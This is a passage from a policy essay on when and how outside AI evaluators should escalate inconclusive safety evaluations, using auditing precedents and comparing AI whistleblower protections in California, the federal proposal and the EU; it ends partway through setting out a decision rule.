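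ISA 705 has an important limit as a model for escalation. It specifies what auditors should write and when they should go to the board, but it does not require them to go to a regulator, which other rules in finance cover.

### Section 10A and its deadlines

In the United States, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act moves an auditor's concern from management to the board and then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. Congress added it in 1995. The steps below follow GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office:

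1. The auditor learns that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred. It informs management as soon as possible and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
2. The auditor reports its conclusions directly to the board if three conditions hold. The likely illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure will probably force the auditor to depart from its standard report or resign.
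3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the auditor does not receive the copy in time, it has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC.

According to OpenJurist's *15 USC 78j1*, the auditor must report to the board "as soon as practicable". The deadlines after that are more exact. If the board gets the report on a Monday, it must notify the SEC by Tuesday. If it doesn't, the auditor must do so by Wednesday.

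This design has three features that would suit AI. The company can report itself, which gives it a reason to cooperate and lets it add its own account. It gains little by stalling, because the auditor does not need its permission and has to wait only a day before reporting. The reports are not public, so a false alarm does less damage than it would in a newspaper.

Section 10A, however, applies only when the auditor has found a likely illegal act, so missing evidence alone does not trigger it. A different American rule is closer to the AI problem. When an auditor resigned or was dismissed, the company had to file a form with the SEC within five business days, according to GAO. The company had to disclose any disagreement with the auditor about the scope of the audit, and any case in which the auditor had said the scope needed to expand significantly but it had not been expanded. An equivalent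 rule for AI could require a developer to tell an authority, after every external evaluation, what the evaluator had requested but not received, so the evaluator would not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

### What the number of reports can show

Auditors very rarely use Section 10A. The SEC received six reports by mid-December 1999, almost four years after the rule took effect, and 23 more by 15 May 2003, a rise from fewer than two a year to about seven. The number seems to have stayed low, at fewer than ten a year according to the SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025). The agency had let the official approval for the paperwork lapse in 2021 because it received too few reports for them to count as a "collection of information".

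One explanation for the low number of reports is that the threat of a report prompts companies to deal with illegal acts themselves, which would be a good sign. Representatives of the American accountants' institute told GAO that in most cases management or the board deals with the illegal act once the auditor raises it, so the auditor has nothing left to report.

The less flattering explanation is that auditors miss illegal acts or keep quiet about them. By May 2003, the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for allegedly failing to report, and five auditors had accepted suspensions of between one and ten years. That is about one alleged failure for every four reports, counting only the failures that the SEC had found and pursued. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) found that, across all reported fraud cases in large American companies between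 1996 and 2004, detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than on auditors, investors or the SEC. This finding is about who detects fraud, so it doesn't tell us how many auditors knew and said nothing.

The conditions are also strict, because all three must hold at once and a company can stop the process at any point by fixing the problem. The count therefore doesn't show whether Section 10A prevents much harm, since nobody knows how many companies behaved better because of it.

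The SEC's experience with auditors' reports does help answer the narrower question of whether a duty to notify would overwhelm the authority with worthless reports. Of the 29 companies that auditors reported, the SEC had brought actions against eight and was investigating ten more. It had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, in some instances because the company had made satisfactory changes. A regulator should welcome a source of leads if more than half of them merit investigation. But the auditors' rule covers likely illegal acts. A duty to report doubts would probably produce more notices, and a smaller share of them would merit investigation.

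### British auditors and London Capital & Finance

British law asks more of the auditors of banks and other regulated financial firms. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets the Treasury prescribe when an auditor must go to a regulator. *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Communications by Auditors) Regulations 2001* list the circumstances. The auditor must report if it reasonably believes that:

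- the firm has broken, or may have broken, a relevant requirement, and the breach may be important to the regulator's decision whether to use its powers;
- what the auditor knows may be important to whether the firm still meets the conditions for being authorised;
- the firm may be unable to stay in business.

The auditor must also report if the law requires it to state that the accounts give a true and fair view and it cannot do so, even if it suspects nothing wrong. An auditor that disclaims an opinion because a bank withheld evidence cannot make that statement, so on the wording of the regulations it must tell the regulator that it could not reach a conclusion. For AI evaluators, this is the closest precedent in finance.

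Reporting is meant to be easy. The ICAEW's *Auditors' obligations to report to the FCA* (2024), a reminder from the chartered accountants' institute, explains that an auditor need not prove its concern, that a report in good faith does not breach confidentiality, and that the duty continues after the auditor has left. The auditor reports directly to the regulator, rather than to the board first as Section 10A requires. Reports go to a dedicated address, and according to the FCA's *Guidance for auditors*, the team behind it acknowledges each one and passes it to the firm's supervisors. Auditors also write some regular reports to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, but the PRA (2016) states that these do not replace the duty to notify. The same should hold for AI evaluators, since a quarterly report could easily come out after the model it covers has been released.

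The best-known failure to report concerns London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold "minibonds" to the public. PwC audited its accounts for the year to April 2016. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the Financial Conduct Authority fined PwC, reconstructs the audit almost day by day:

- By 8 September 2016, PwC suspected that LCF might be involved in fraud. LCF had not provided bank statements, signed loan agreements or evidence for property valuations, and a senior person there had behaved aggressively towards the auditors.
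- By 13 September, the auditors were taking legal advice on how to word an email so that it would not alert LCF to their suspicions.
- On 20 September, they filed an internal report about possible money laundering.
- On 27 September, they changed or abandoned several audit tests for lack of evidence.
- By 10 October, PwC had satisfied itself that it could sign a clean opinion.

PwC never reported its suspicions to the FCA. LCF collapsed in January 2019 after selling minibonds with a face value of about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. Figures in the notice imply that LCF issued roughly £174 million of this, nearly three-quarters, after April 2017, more than seven months after PwC first became suspicious. Nobody can say whether the FCA would have stopped those sales if PwC had reported.

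The £15 million fine was the first that the FCA had imposed on an audit firm (FCA, 2024). It came almost eight years after the audit, so the threat of punishment had not been very immediate.

Two details of the case matter for AI. PwC's suspicion grew largely out of missing information, so British auditors already treat a refusal to provide information as possible evidence about the client. The FCA also held that PwC should have reported what it had believed in September, even if it no longer suspected fraud when it signed the clean opinion. That may be right for suspected fraud, because a fraudster can persuade an auditor to drop a valid suspicion, but it would be excessive for an inconclusive AI evaluation. If the developer supplies the missing transcripts and they settle the question, there is no longer anything useful to tell the authority.

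### Does the comparison with auditors hold?

The most serious objection is that auditors usually report suspected breaches, while AI evaluators often can report only that they don't know. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the British rule on true and fair accounts and the American form for departing auditors can both require a disclosure about unfinished work. But AI evaluators routinely fail to reach a conclusion, which is unusual for auditors. If every inconclusive evaluation led to a notice, the authority would get one with nearly every major release and would soon stop reading them.

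Supporters can answer by limiting the duty to cases where the possible harm is catastrophic, the developer withheld something specific that would have reduced the doubt, and it offered no adequate substitute. The authority would then receive notices about problems that a developer can fix. If the doubt remains because nobody has invented a good enough test, most of what the authority would learn from a notice about one model would be true of every other model, so a general annual report would be enough. How much doubt should trigger the duty is a harder question that needs separate treatment.

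Auditors also know what evidence to expect. PwC's team regarded the missing material as "deliverables that you would expect to get on every audit", so LCF's failure to hand it over was suspicious. AI evaluators can't expect to get a version of the model without refusal training in every evaluation, because only some developers provide one. A developer may also withhold it out of ordinary caution about security, so withholding it is weaker evidence that something is wrong than LCF's failure was.

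Some partial standards now exist, such as the EU Code's 20 business days and the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in their earlier paper. A law could treat failure to meet such standards as equivalent to a scope limitation. This would work reasonably well for access, but it would not show whether the tests were any good, and the profession is further behind on judging that. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and think that the upper two, which would let outsiders rely much less on the company's word, are not yet feasible. A rule requiring notice whenever an auditor could not rule out serious deception by the company would therefore apply to every audit today.

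An auditor who reports recklessly or stays silent can lose the right to practise, whereas anyone can set up as an AI evaluator. Accreditation would solve this problem, but it doesn't exist yet. Until it does, a legislature could limit the duty to evaluators that developers appoint to meet a legal requirement or a code, and let others notify if they wish. It would also need to choose penalties carefully. A small non-profit could not afford a fine like PwC's £15 million, and the prospect of one might drive good evaluators out of the work. Once accreditation exists, suspending it for a few years would be a more sensible punishment.

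The British duty depends partly on what the auditor believes, and in the LCF case the FCA established PwC's belief from internal emails and meeting notes. Evaluators under a similar duty might learn not to write their worries down, which would make their work worse. To prevent this, the duty should depend on facts that both sides can check, such as the days available and the access the evaluator requested and received. An evaluator then couldn't escape the duty by avoiding suspicion, and it wouldn't have to accuse its client.

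Finally, the auditor of a British bank knows which authority to notify. For an AI developer that has signed the EU Code, the natural recipient would be the AI Office. In the United States, the recipient depends on the state, and the state channels are for reporting incidents. A legislature could fix this part of the problem cheaply by naming one office and giving it a secure inbox, but the inbox would be of little use without staff who can assess the notifications.

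The comparison with finance supports only a narrow duty to notify. Finance offers good models for the order of the steps, the deadlines and the protection of those who report, but it has no settled standard for how much evidence is enough that AI evaluators could adopt. They would have to develop their own. The case for a duty is therefore strongest where the developer has refused something that evaluators elsewhere routinely get.

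### A dated ladder for the ten-day evaluation

The ladder below is an illustration with invented dates, and no law or standard prescribes it. The order of recipients comes from GovAI, and the deadlines near the end come from Section 10A. In this example, testing starts on Monday 1 March 2027, and the developer plans to release the model three weeks later.

| Date | Working day | Step |
|---|---|---|
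| Before 1 March | – | The contract names a senior safety employee, a board committee and a public authority, and allows the evaluator to contact each of them. |
| Monday 1 March | 1 | The evaluator asks in writing for the model's written reasoning and for a version without refusal training. |
| Wednesday 3 March | 3 | The developer refuses. The evaluator writes to the senior safety employee the same day, explains what the refusals prevent, and asks for a solution or specific reasons by Friday. |
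| Friday 5 March | 5 | The evaluator has no adequate answer and informs the board committee. |
| Friday 12 March | 10 | Testing ends. The evaluator sends the committee a report stating that it can give no conclusion on biological weapons. |
| Monday 15 March | 11 | If the doubt remains, the committee must notify the authority by the end of the day and send the evaluator a copy. |
| Tuesday 16 March | 12 | If no copy has arrived, the evaluator sends its own report to the authority. |
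| Monday 22 March | 16 | Planned release. |

The developer can stop this process at any point before the notice by providing the access or an adequate substitute, or by postponing the release. Postponement is a good response to the risk of biological weapons, where most of the danger comes from members of the public using the model, but it would be a poor response to a model that might escape human control, since the developer could keep using it internally.

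In this ladder, the board committee has known about the refusals since 5 March, so the report on 12 March should not surprise it. One business day is still very little time to consider a report on biological weapons, and the deadline would be unreasonable if the evaluator had said nothing until testing ended.

The evaluator should skip these steps and go straight to the authority, as a British auditor would, if the tests unexpectedly show signs that the model can give serious help with a weapon, or if the evaluator finds that the developer has deceived it. Waiting for the board gives the developer a chance to offer an innocent explanation, which is much less useful when the evaluator has reason to distrust whatever it is told.

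The notice can be short. It needs the same facts as a public access statement, plus the developer's reasons for refusing and the evidence that would settle the matter. The authority should keep it confidential, as the SEC does with Section 10A reports. The evaluator can still publish a less detailed statement if its contract allows.

On these dates, the authority would have three full working days before the release. That is short notice, but it comes almost four weeks before the AI Office might see the evaluator's report under the EU Code. The authority would have time to ask the developer for its own biological test results, but not to repeat the tests. If it received no good answer, it would have to ask for a delay or let the release go ahead with the doubt on record.

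An evaluator could try most of these steps now. Every step up to 12 March stays inside the developer, so even a strict confidentiality clause should not prevent it. But without a statute, the evaluator would need the developer's consent to take the 16 March step.

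## The case for relying on protected whistleblowers

In the ladder above, the evaluator can take its doubts to a public authority only if a statute or the developer allows it. Supporters of the fourth view would give the evaluator no duty to escalate, and would instead change the law to protect individuals who decide to warn an authority. The law would forbid employers to punish a researcher at the evaluator or an employee of the developer for giving such a warning, and would override any contract that prohibited it.

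American law protects whistleblowers reasonably well when they are among certain employees of developers, but poorly when they work for evaluators. European law covers both groups.

### Why leave the decision to individuals

A duty to notify needs a trigger that a legislature writes in advance, and it is hard to write a good one for inconclusive evaluations. Two teams can have the same ten days and the same refusals but quite different worries, perhaps because one noticed that the model's answers became vague at exactly the step an attacker would find hardest. A rule based on days and refusals would treat both teams the same, but a researcher who has read the transcripts can give that difference some weight. People who have something to lose by speaking are also unlikely to do so over a routine gap in the evidence, so an authority should get fewer empty reports than under a general duty.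 However, the fear of losing a job also deters people with good evidence.

Legal protection for individuals can also work when the evaluator's management keeps quiet, because any member of the team can go to the authority without persuading management first. A manager may want another contract, or may think the doubt too small to mention. A duty to notify would make that silence illegal, but someone would still have to discover it, and the penalty may come years later. The FCA fined PwC almost eight years after the audit.

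Some insiders want to speak. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

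The statistics on whistleblowing in other industries look encouraging, but they may not carry over to inconclusive AI evaluations. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites figures showing that whistleblowers brought 40% of frauds to light, against 16.5% for internal audits. This fits what Dyck and colleagues found about large American companies. However, a fraud has at least one insider who knows about it. After an inconclusive evaluation, there may be nobody who knows whether the risk is real, because nobody has run the test that would settle the question. A whistleblower could still usefully reveal that the test is missing, but not what it would have found.

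Even Ganz and Koch, two leading advocates of these protections, don't think the protections are enough. Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and Ganz is affiliated with the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, an opinion piece on California's law, they object that reporting catastrophic risks should not depend on charity and on individuals willing to lose their livelihoods. They would prefer the state to require more detailed reports from developers.

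Whistleblowers may also struggle to prove why an employer acted against them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a colleague with a similar worry might well assume that she was dismissed for objecting.

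### California's two groups of employees

California already had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, when it passed SB 53. That general law covers employees in every industry, but only when they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. They can report to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem.

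SB 53 made this old protection more useful by giving developers new legal duties. Any employee of a developer can now report, for example, a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk or a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees can for the first time correct their companies' statements about safety frameworks, although only to the authorities.

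SB 53 lets a smaller group, "covered employees", report more. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts people's health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". According to the text on the legal publisher FindLaw's site, they can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

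It isn't clear how many people this group includes. LawAI thinks a court could count only the few people who deal with catastrophic risk, or anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. An employee who tests models for biological weapons risk would almost certainly qualify, but a lawyer who edits the transparency report might not.

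Covered employees can report a danger under California's SB 53 before anyone is hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* overstates the law's weakness when it lists employees as unprotected before harm occurs. The newspaper is right that the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is high. LawAI notes that New York's general law covers significant harm to even one person.

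If a developer retaliates, the covered employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a large developer, so the main deterrent is probably the damages an employee could win.

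Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send them monthly updates on their reports, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. LawAI notes that an employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. When results are inconclusive, an employee who honestly worries about a risk but has little evidence that it is real could use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the developer identified and punished them.

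### How evaluators dropped out of SB 53

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors and board members as well as employees. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert panel had recommended covering third parties too. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the restrictions on who was protected appeared in the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, and a week later the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Ganz and Koch write that the legislature also cut protections for third-party evaluators at the last minute.

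The reasons are only partly public. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies worried about their trade secrets, and that the more people the law protected, the more might use it unfairly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he couldn't recall the details. These concerns would be a good reason not to protect leaks to the press, but they are a weaker reason to exclude evaluators from reporting to the Attorney General, since SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports to that office from the state's public records law.

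The general whistleblower law still protects an evaluator's staff from retaliation by their own employer. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm guide, says the law covers reports about wrongdoing by third parties. A Californian evaluator therefore could not lawfully dismiss a researcher for telling a state agency that a developer had published a misleading safety statement. But the law would probably not stop the developer from ending the researcher's access to its models or asking the evaluator to send someone else next time.

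LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really its employees. Members of an embedded team could perhaps try this argument, but it would not help someone who tested a model remotely for ten days.

### The federal bill and the proposed amendments

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as must-pass. Neither version had become law by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

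The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law related to AI, or of a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The U.S. Senate text leaves a gap in protection for evaluators' staff because it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work. A developer that pays a freelance tester directly is barred from retaliating against that tester. A researcher on an evaluator's payroll would appear to have the same protection against the evaluator. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that, on a plain reading, the researcher has no protection against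 the developer, which is the company the researcher would be reporting.

Their paper, which AIWI and CARMA produced in July 2026, proposes several changes to close this gap:

- The bill would cover "persons" instead of "individuals", which under federal definitions includes organisations.
- It would protect anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.
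- The ban on retaliation would bind any entity whose written contract lets it influence that person's work for the developer, whether or not it pays.
- Evaluators and their staff could go straight to a federal court if a complaint to the Secretary of Labor did not suit their situation.

The written agreement is a sensible test. METR and Transluce have both worked with developers without taking a fee, so a law that covered only paid evaluators would miss some of the best-placed ones.

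Gitau and colleagues support the proposed amendments with precedents, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The Department of Labor at first read that law so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases failed, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR* the Supreme Court held that it also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. This precedent supports the amendments only in part, because the employees in *Lawson* sued their own employer, the contractor. The amendments would also stop a client from punishing its contractor's staff and perhaps the contractor itself.

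### What European law already covers

EU law has protected whistleblowers in the evaluators' position for years. Directive 2019/1937 sets minimum rules that every member state must write into its own law. It covers the self-employed, volunteers, and people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A whistleblower can report another organisation they dealt with through work, so a researcher at an evaluator in Paris can report a developer without having been its employee.

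The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025, so for about eight months anyone who reported a breach of the Act there could not be sure that the directive protected them. The channel accepts anonymous reports and lets the Office ask the sender further questions. Ganz and Koch, who both advised on the channel, suggested that American insiders might turn to it if they found no expert authority at home.

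People outside the EU can use the channel but may not get the protection. A researcher in London or San Francisco who was dismissed after writing to the AI Office would probably have to rely on British or Californian law. This is a serious limit, since many of the best-known evaluators are based in Britain and the United States.

The directive gives authorities seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to tell the sender what they have done about it. Three months is too long for a model due out in three weeks, though an authority can act sooner.

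The directive also protects whistleblowers who go to the press or the public, but only in limited circumstances. These include having reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, and having reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. Advocates in the United States seem undecided about copying this. Gitau and colleagues recommended adding a similar rule to the federal bill. Ganz and Koch worked on that document too, but their guide, dated the same month, advised against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in American law.

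### A danger that breaks no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, but an inconclusive evaluation may not involve any wrongdoing. The developer may have followed every rule and still be about to release a model that nobody has shown to be safe.

In Europe, the whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns a breach. The directive defines this broadly, covering reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models and to assess and reduce those risks, so a researcher could report a suspicion that a developer was about to release a model without adequate evaluation. The developer's refusals of access would support that suspicion. If the developer had provided everything and doubt remained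 only because no good enough test existed, the researcher would probably have no breach to report.

Most employees in California may have no violation to report before a model is released, unless the developer has already broken a promise in its safety framework. A misleading account of the evaluation would violate SB 53, but the developer usually publishes that account on the day it releases the model.

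Covered employees don't need to report a violation, but they do need reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger". Suppose, in an invented example, that a covered employee thinks there is still a 7% chance that the model can seriously help with a biological weapon. Most people would call that danger substantial, but it is less clearly specific, because the employee's worry comes mainly from the weakness of the tests, and a court might want evidence about the model itself. Employees don't need proof, so Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy overstated the difficulty when she told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But LawAI also expects such a high and hard-to-calculate threshold to discourage people from reporting.

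The federal bill has a lower threshold of harm. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not required a looming catastrophe. The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a problem, however. Gitau and colleagues want to delete it because the whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. After an inconclusive evaluation, the obvious defence would be that the developer had hired an outside team to look into the risk.

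### Warnings that are part of the job

A researcher at an evaluator who writes "we could not exclude this risk" is doing their job. Lawyers call this "duty speech", and in some places an employer can argue that it is ordinary work rather than whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch warn in their guide that American states don't protect it consistently.

California's general whistleblower law, in the version on FindLaw, applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53's own whistleblower section has no such phrase, even though the employees it covers are by definition people whose job is to assess or manage risk. If a developer's biosecurity lead lost a promotion for sending a manager a memo about a missing test, the company could argue that the memo was routine work and therefore not protected. The argument might well fail, since the section expressly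 protects reports to managers and makes no exception for job duties, but the employee would have to go to court to find out.

The federal bill doesn't address the point either. Because a letter to the Attorney General is much harder to dismiss as routine than a memo to a manager, this uncertainty could push careful employees to go outside the company earlier. That would be bad for developers too. A sentence like the one in California's general law would remove the uncertainty. The EU directive covers information that people acquire through their work, with no exception for those whose work is to look for problems.

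### Confidentiality agreements and the evaluator's contract

SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. That provision does not mention contracts with evaluators. Ganz and Koch warn that a non-disclosure agreement can therefore forbid an evaluator from approaching the developer's board, a regulator or the public, even when the evaluator fears imminent mass harm.

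The federal bill would prevent people from signing away their rights, but Gitau and colleagues think this comes too late, because an employee who doesn't know that a clause is unenforceable, or can't afford to dispute it, will stay silent anyway. They propose a ban on agreements that discourage reporting, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The SEC has used this rule repeatedly against such clauses, and it doesn't have to show that a clause stopped anyone from reporting. The EU directive also makes waivers ineffective, and a whistleblower who breaks a confidentiality clause is not liable if they had reasonable grounds to think that the report was necessary to reveal a breach.

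None of this necessarily protects the evaluator's business. A developer could obey every rule on retaliation and still hire a different evaluator next time. The researcher would keep their job, but their employer would have lost an important client, and they might expect colleagues to resent the loss.

The directive goes further than American law here, because it also protects organisations that the whistleblower works for and forbids cancelling a contract for goods or services early as retaliation. But a whistleblower under the directive must be an individual, so the protection is clearer when a researcher reports than when the evaluator sends a warning in its own name. A decision not to renew a contract is also hard to challenge, because developers change evaluators for ordinary reasons.

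A warning that several colleagues have checked and the organisation has approved will usually be more reliable than one from a single worried employee, yet the law gives the single employee more protection. The AIWI and CARMA proposal to cover "persons" would reduce this imbalance in the United States.

### Who could speak about the ten-day evaluation

The hypothetical case has two versions, one with the developer and the evaluator both in California and one with both in the EU. The table assumes that each person has reasonable grounds for reporting.

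| Who | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee who assesses biological risk | Can report the danger itself or a violation of law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager; the developer may not retaliate | Can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the AI Office or a national authority; the developer may not retaliate |
| Developer's employee with no safety role | Can report violations of law only, to a government agency or internally; the developer may not retaliate | Same as above |
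| Researcher at the evaluator | Can report violations of law only; the evaluator may not retaliate, but the developer probably can | Can report a suspected breach; neither company may retaliate |
| Freelance tester whom the developer pays | No clear protection | Same as the evaluator's researcher |
| The evaluator as an organisation | No protection | Some protection if a member of staff reports; unclear if it sends the warning itself |

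In the EU, the evaluator's researcher could write to the AI Office as soon as the developer refused the two requests, and should describe the refusals as signs that the evaluation would be inadequate. If the researcher only expressed unease about biological weapons, it would be easier to argue that the letter did not concern a breach.

In California, the developer's own biosecurity employee has the best protection, and may also know why the company refused the evaluator's requests and whether it ran the missing tests itself. The evaluator's researcher has much less protection and may be under a confidentiality clause, but can still make sure that this employee receives the evaluator's report. The employee could more easily show reasonable cause if the report said that the evaluator could not rule out serious help with biological weapons and that the company had withheld what the evaluator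 needed. The employee could then call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline before the release.

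## When an inconclusive evaluation should trigger a warning

A sensible threshold for warning lies between any doubt and proven danger, because almost every evaluation leaves some doubt and an inconclusive one never proves danger. The exact point depends on how likely the danger is, how much a warning would help and how much harm a false alarm would do. People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

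### Who bears the burden of proof

One side thinks a developer should have to show that its model is safe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers have not come close to doing this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is very pessimistic about advanced AI, published the piece as its authors' own view. The piece covers the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all dated between December 2023 and March 2025.

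They mainly complain that developers write as if their tests measured everything a model can do. They insert "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its basic safeguards were appropriate for all its current models. They insert "we assess to" into Google DeepMind's description of its plans for models that pose severe risks, because the company can act only on the risks it has noticed. They also argue that none of the five companies deals adequately with false negatives, where a test misses a real danger. OpenAI's framework let the company investigate and overrule results that seemed too alarming, but gave it no way to detect results that were too reassuring.

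Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate how likely their tests are to miss a danger, how likely their safeguards are to fail and how much risk remains, and to state how much risk they will accept. They point out that NASA often publishes such estimates, along with the thresholds that would make it stop. They also object to Anthropic's reason for leaving highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, which was that the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. That lack of understanding does not justify the omission, although an estimate that the risk was below a certain level would.

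Some of this criticism is dated, because Anthropic now publishes risk reports that rate certain risks as "low" or "very low". These ratings are not probabilities, but they are closer to what the critics wanted. The underlying complaint still has some force, since METR called one of those reports "far from adequate" in October 2026. Mowshowitz also argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model passes every test for a dangerous property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests.

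The other side thinks that anyone who wants to delay a release should have to show some sign of danger. Nobody can prove that a model is harmless, so a strict duty to prove safety would block every advanced model, including very useful ones. Collman and colleagues might accept that, because they think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, but people who think disaster is unlikely would not. Numbers might not settle the dispute either. A developer could put the risk at 0.1% and a critic at 20%, with no test to decide between them. Collman and colleagues reply that much of the reason for giving numbers is to expose them to this kind of criticism.

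Both sides are mainly arguing about whether a developer may build or release a model, but a warning should require much less evidence than a ban. Lawyers usefully distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the court. The developer has the model and the internal test results, so it should produce the evidence, whether or not it must also prove that the model is safe. The evaluator should have to explain exactly what it could not check and why that matters. It could then warn without proving danger, and the developer could respond by supplying the missing evidence.

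### How much doubt a clean result leaves

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing a model, that it has a 2% chance of having a dangerous capability, and suppose the evaluator's tests never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 20 would be dangerous.

If the tests catch the capability 90% of the time, they find 18 of the dangerous models and miss two. The other 982 models get a clean result, so a model with a clean result has a 2 in 982 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.2%. If the tests catch the capability only 30% of the time, they miss 14 dangerous models, and that chance rises to 14 in 994, or about 1.4%.

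In general, if p is the chance of danger before testing and d is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, the chance after a clean result is:

p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

The starting estimate matters as much as the tests. With the weaker tests, a starting estimate of 2% falls to about 1.4%, while one of 0.1% falls to about 0.07%. An evaluator can base its starting estimate on how similar models performed, but two careful evaluators could easily differ by a factor of ten.

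### Whether a refusal is evidence of danger

Suppose that, in the ten-day case, the access the developer refused would have raised the share of dangers caught from 30% to 90%. Then the refusals are why the remaining risk is 1.4% rather than 0.2%, whatever the developer's motive.

The refusals might also mean that the developer has something to hide. Suppose developers of dangerous models refuse access twice as often as other developers. A refusal then doubles the odds of danger from 14:980 to 28:980, which raises the probability from 1.4% to about 2.8%.

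The factor of two is a guess, and it may be too high because a developer can't hide a capability it doesn't know about. If only half the developers of dangerous models know about the danger, and the rest refuse as often as anyone else, the chance rises only to about 2.1%.

Developers also have innocent reasons to refuse access. Charnock and colleagues mention that deep access could expose trade secrets or help attackers if information leaked, and that companies may lack the staff to set it up safely. They think developers can probably manage these problems with measures other industries use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and supervised reading rooms. A developer that refuses a request but offers supervised access is therefore less suspicious than one that offers nothing.

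A refusal can also be stronger evidence of danger when refusals are rare. If 80% of developers with harmless models refuse, developers with dangerous models can refuse at most 1.25 times as often, so a refusal would raise the chance of danger from 1.4% to at most about 1.8%. If only 5% of developers with harmless models refuse, the ratio could be as high as 20, and a refusal could raise the chance to about 22%. Refusals will therefore become more informative as good access becomes normal.

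The evaluator shouldn't count the two refusals as separate signs of danger, because a single cautious policy could easily explain both. Counting them separately would double the odds twice, giving a probability of about 5.4%.

### A rule for when to warn

Even a good estimate of the danger doesn't tell an evaluator whether to warn. It also needs to compare what happens with and without a warning. Let:

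- p be the chance that the danger is real;
- h be the chance that a warning would prevent the harm if the danger is real;
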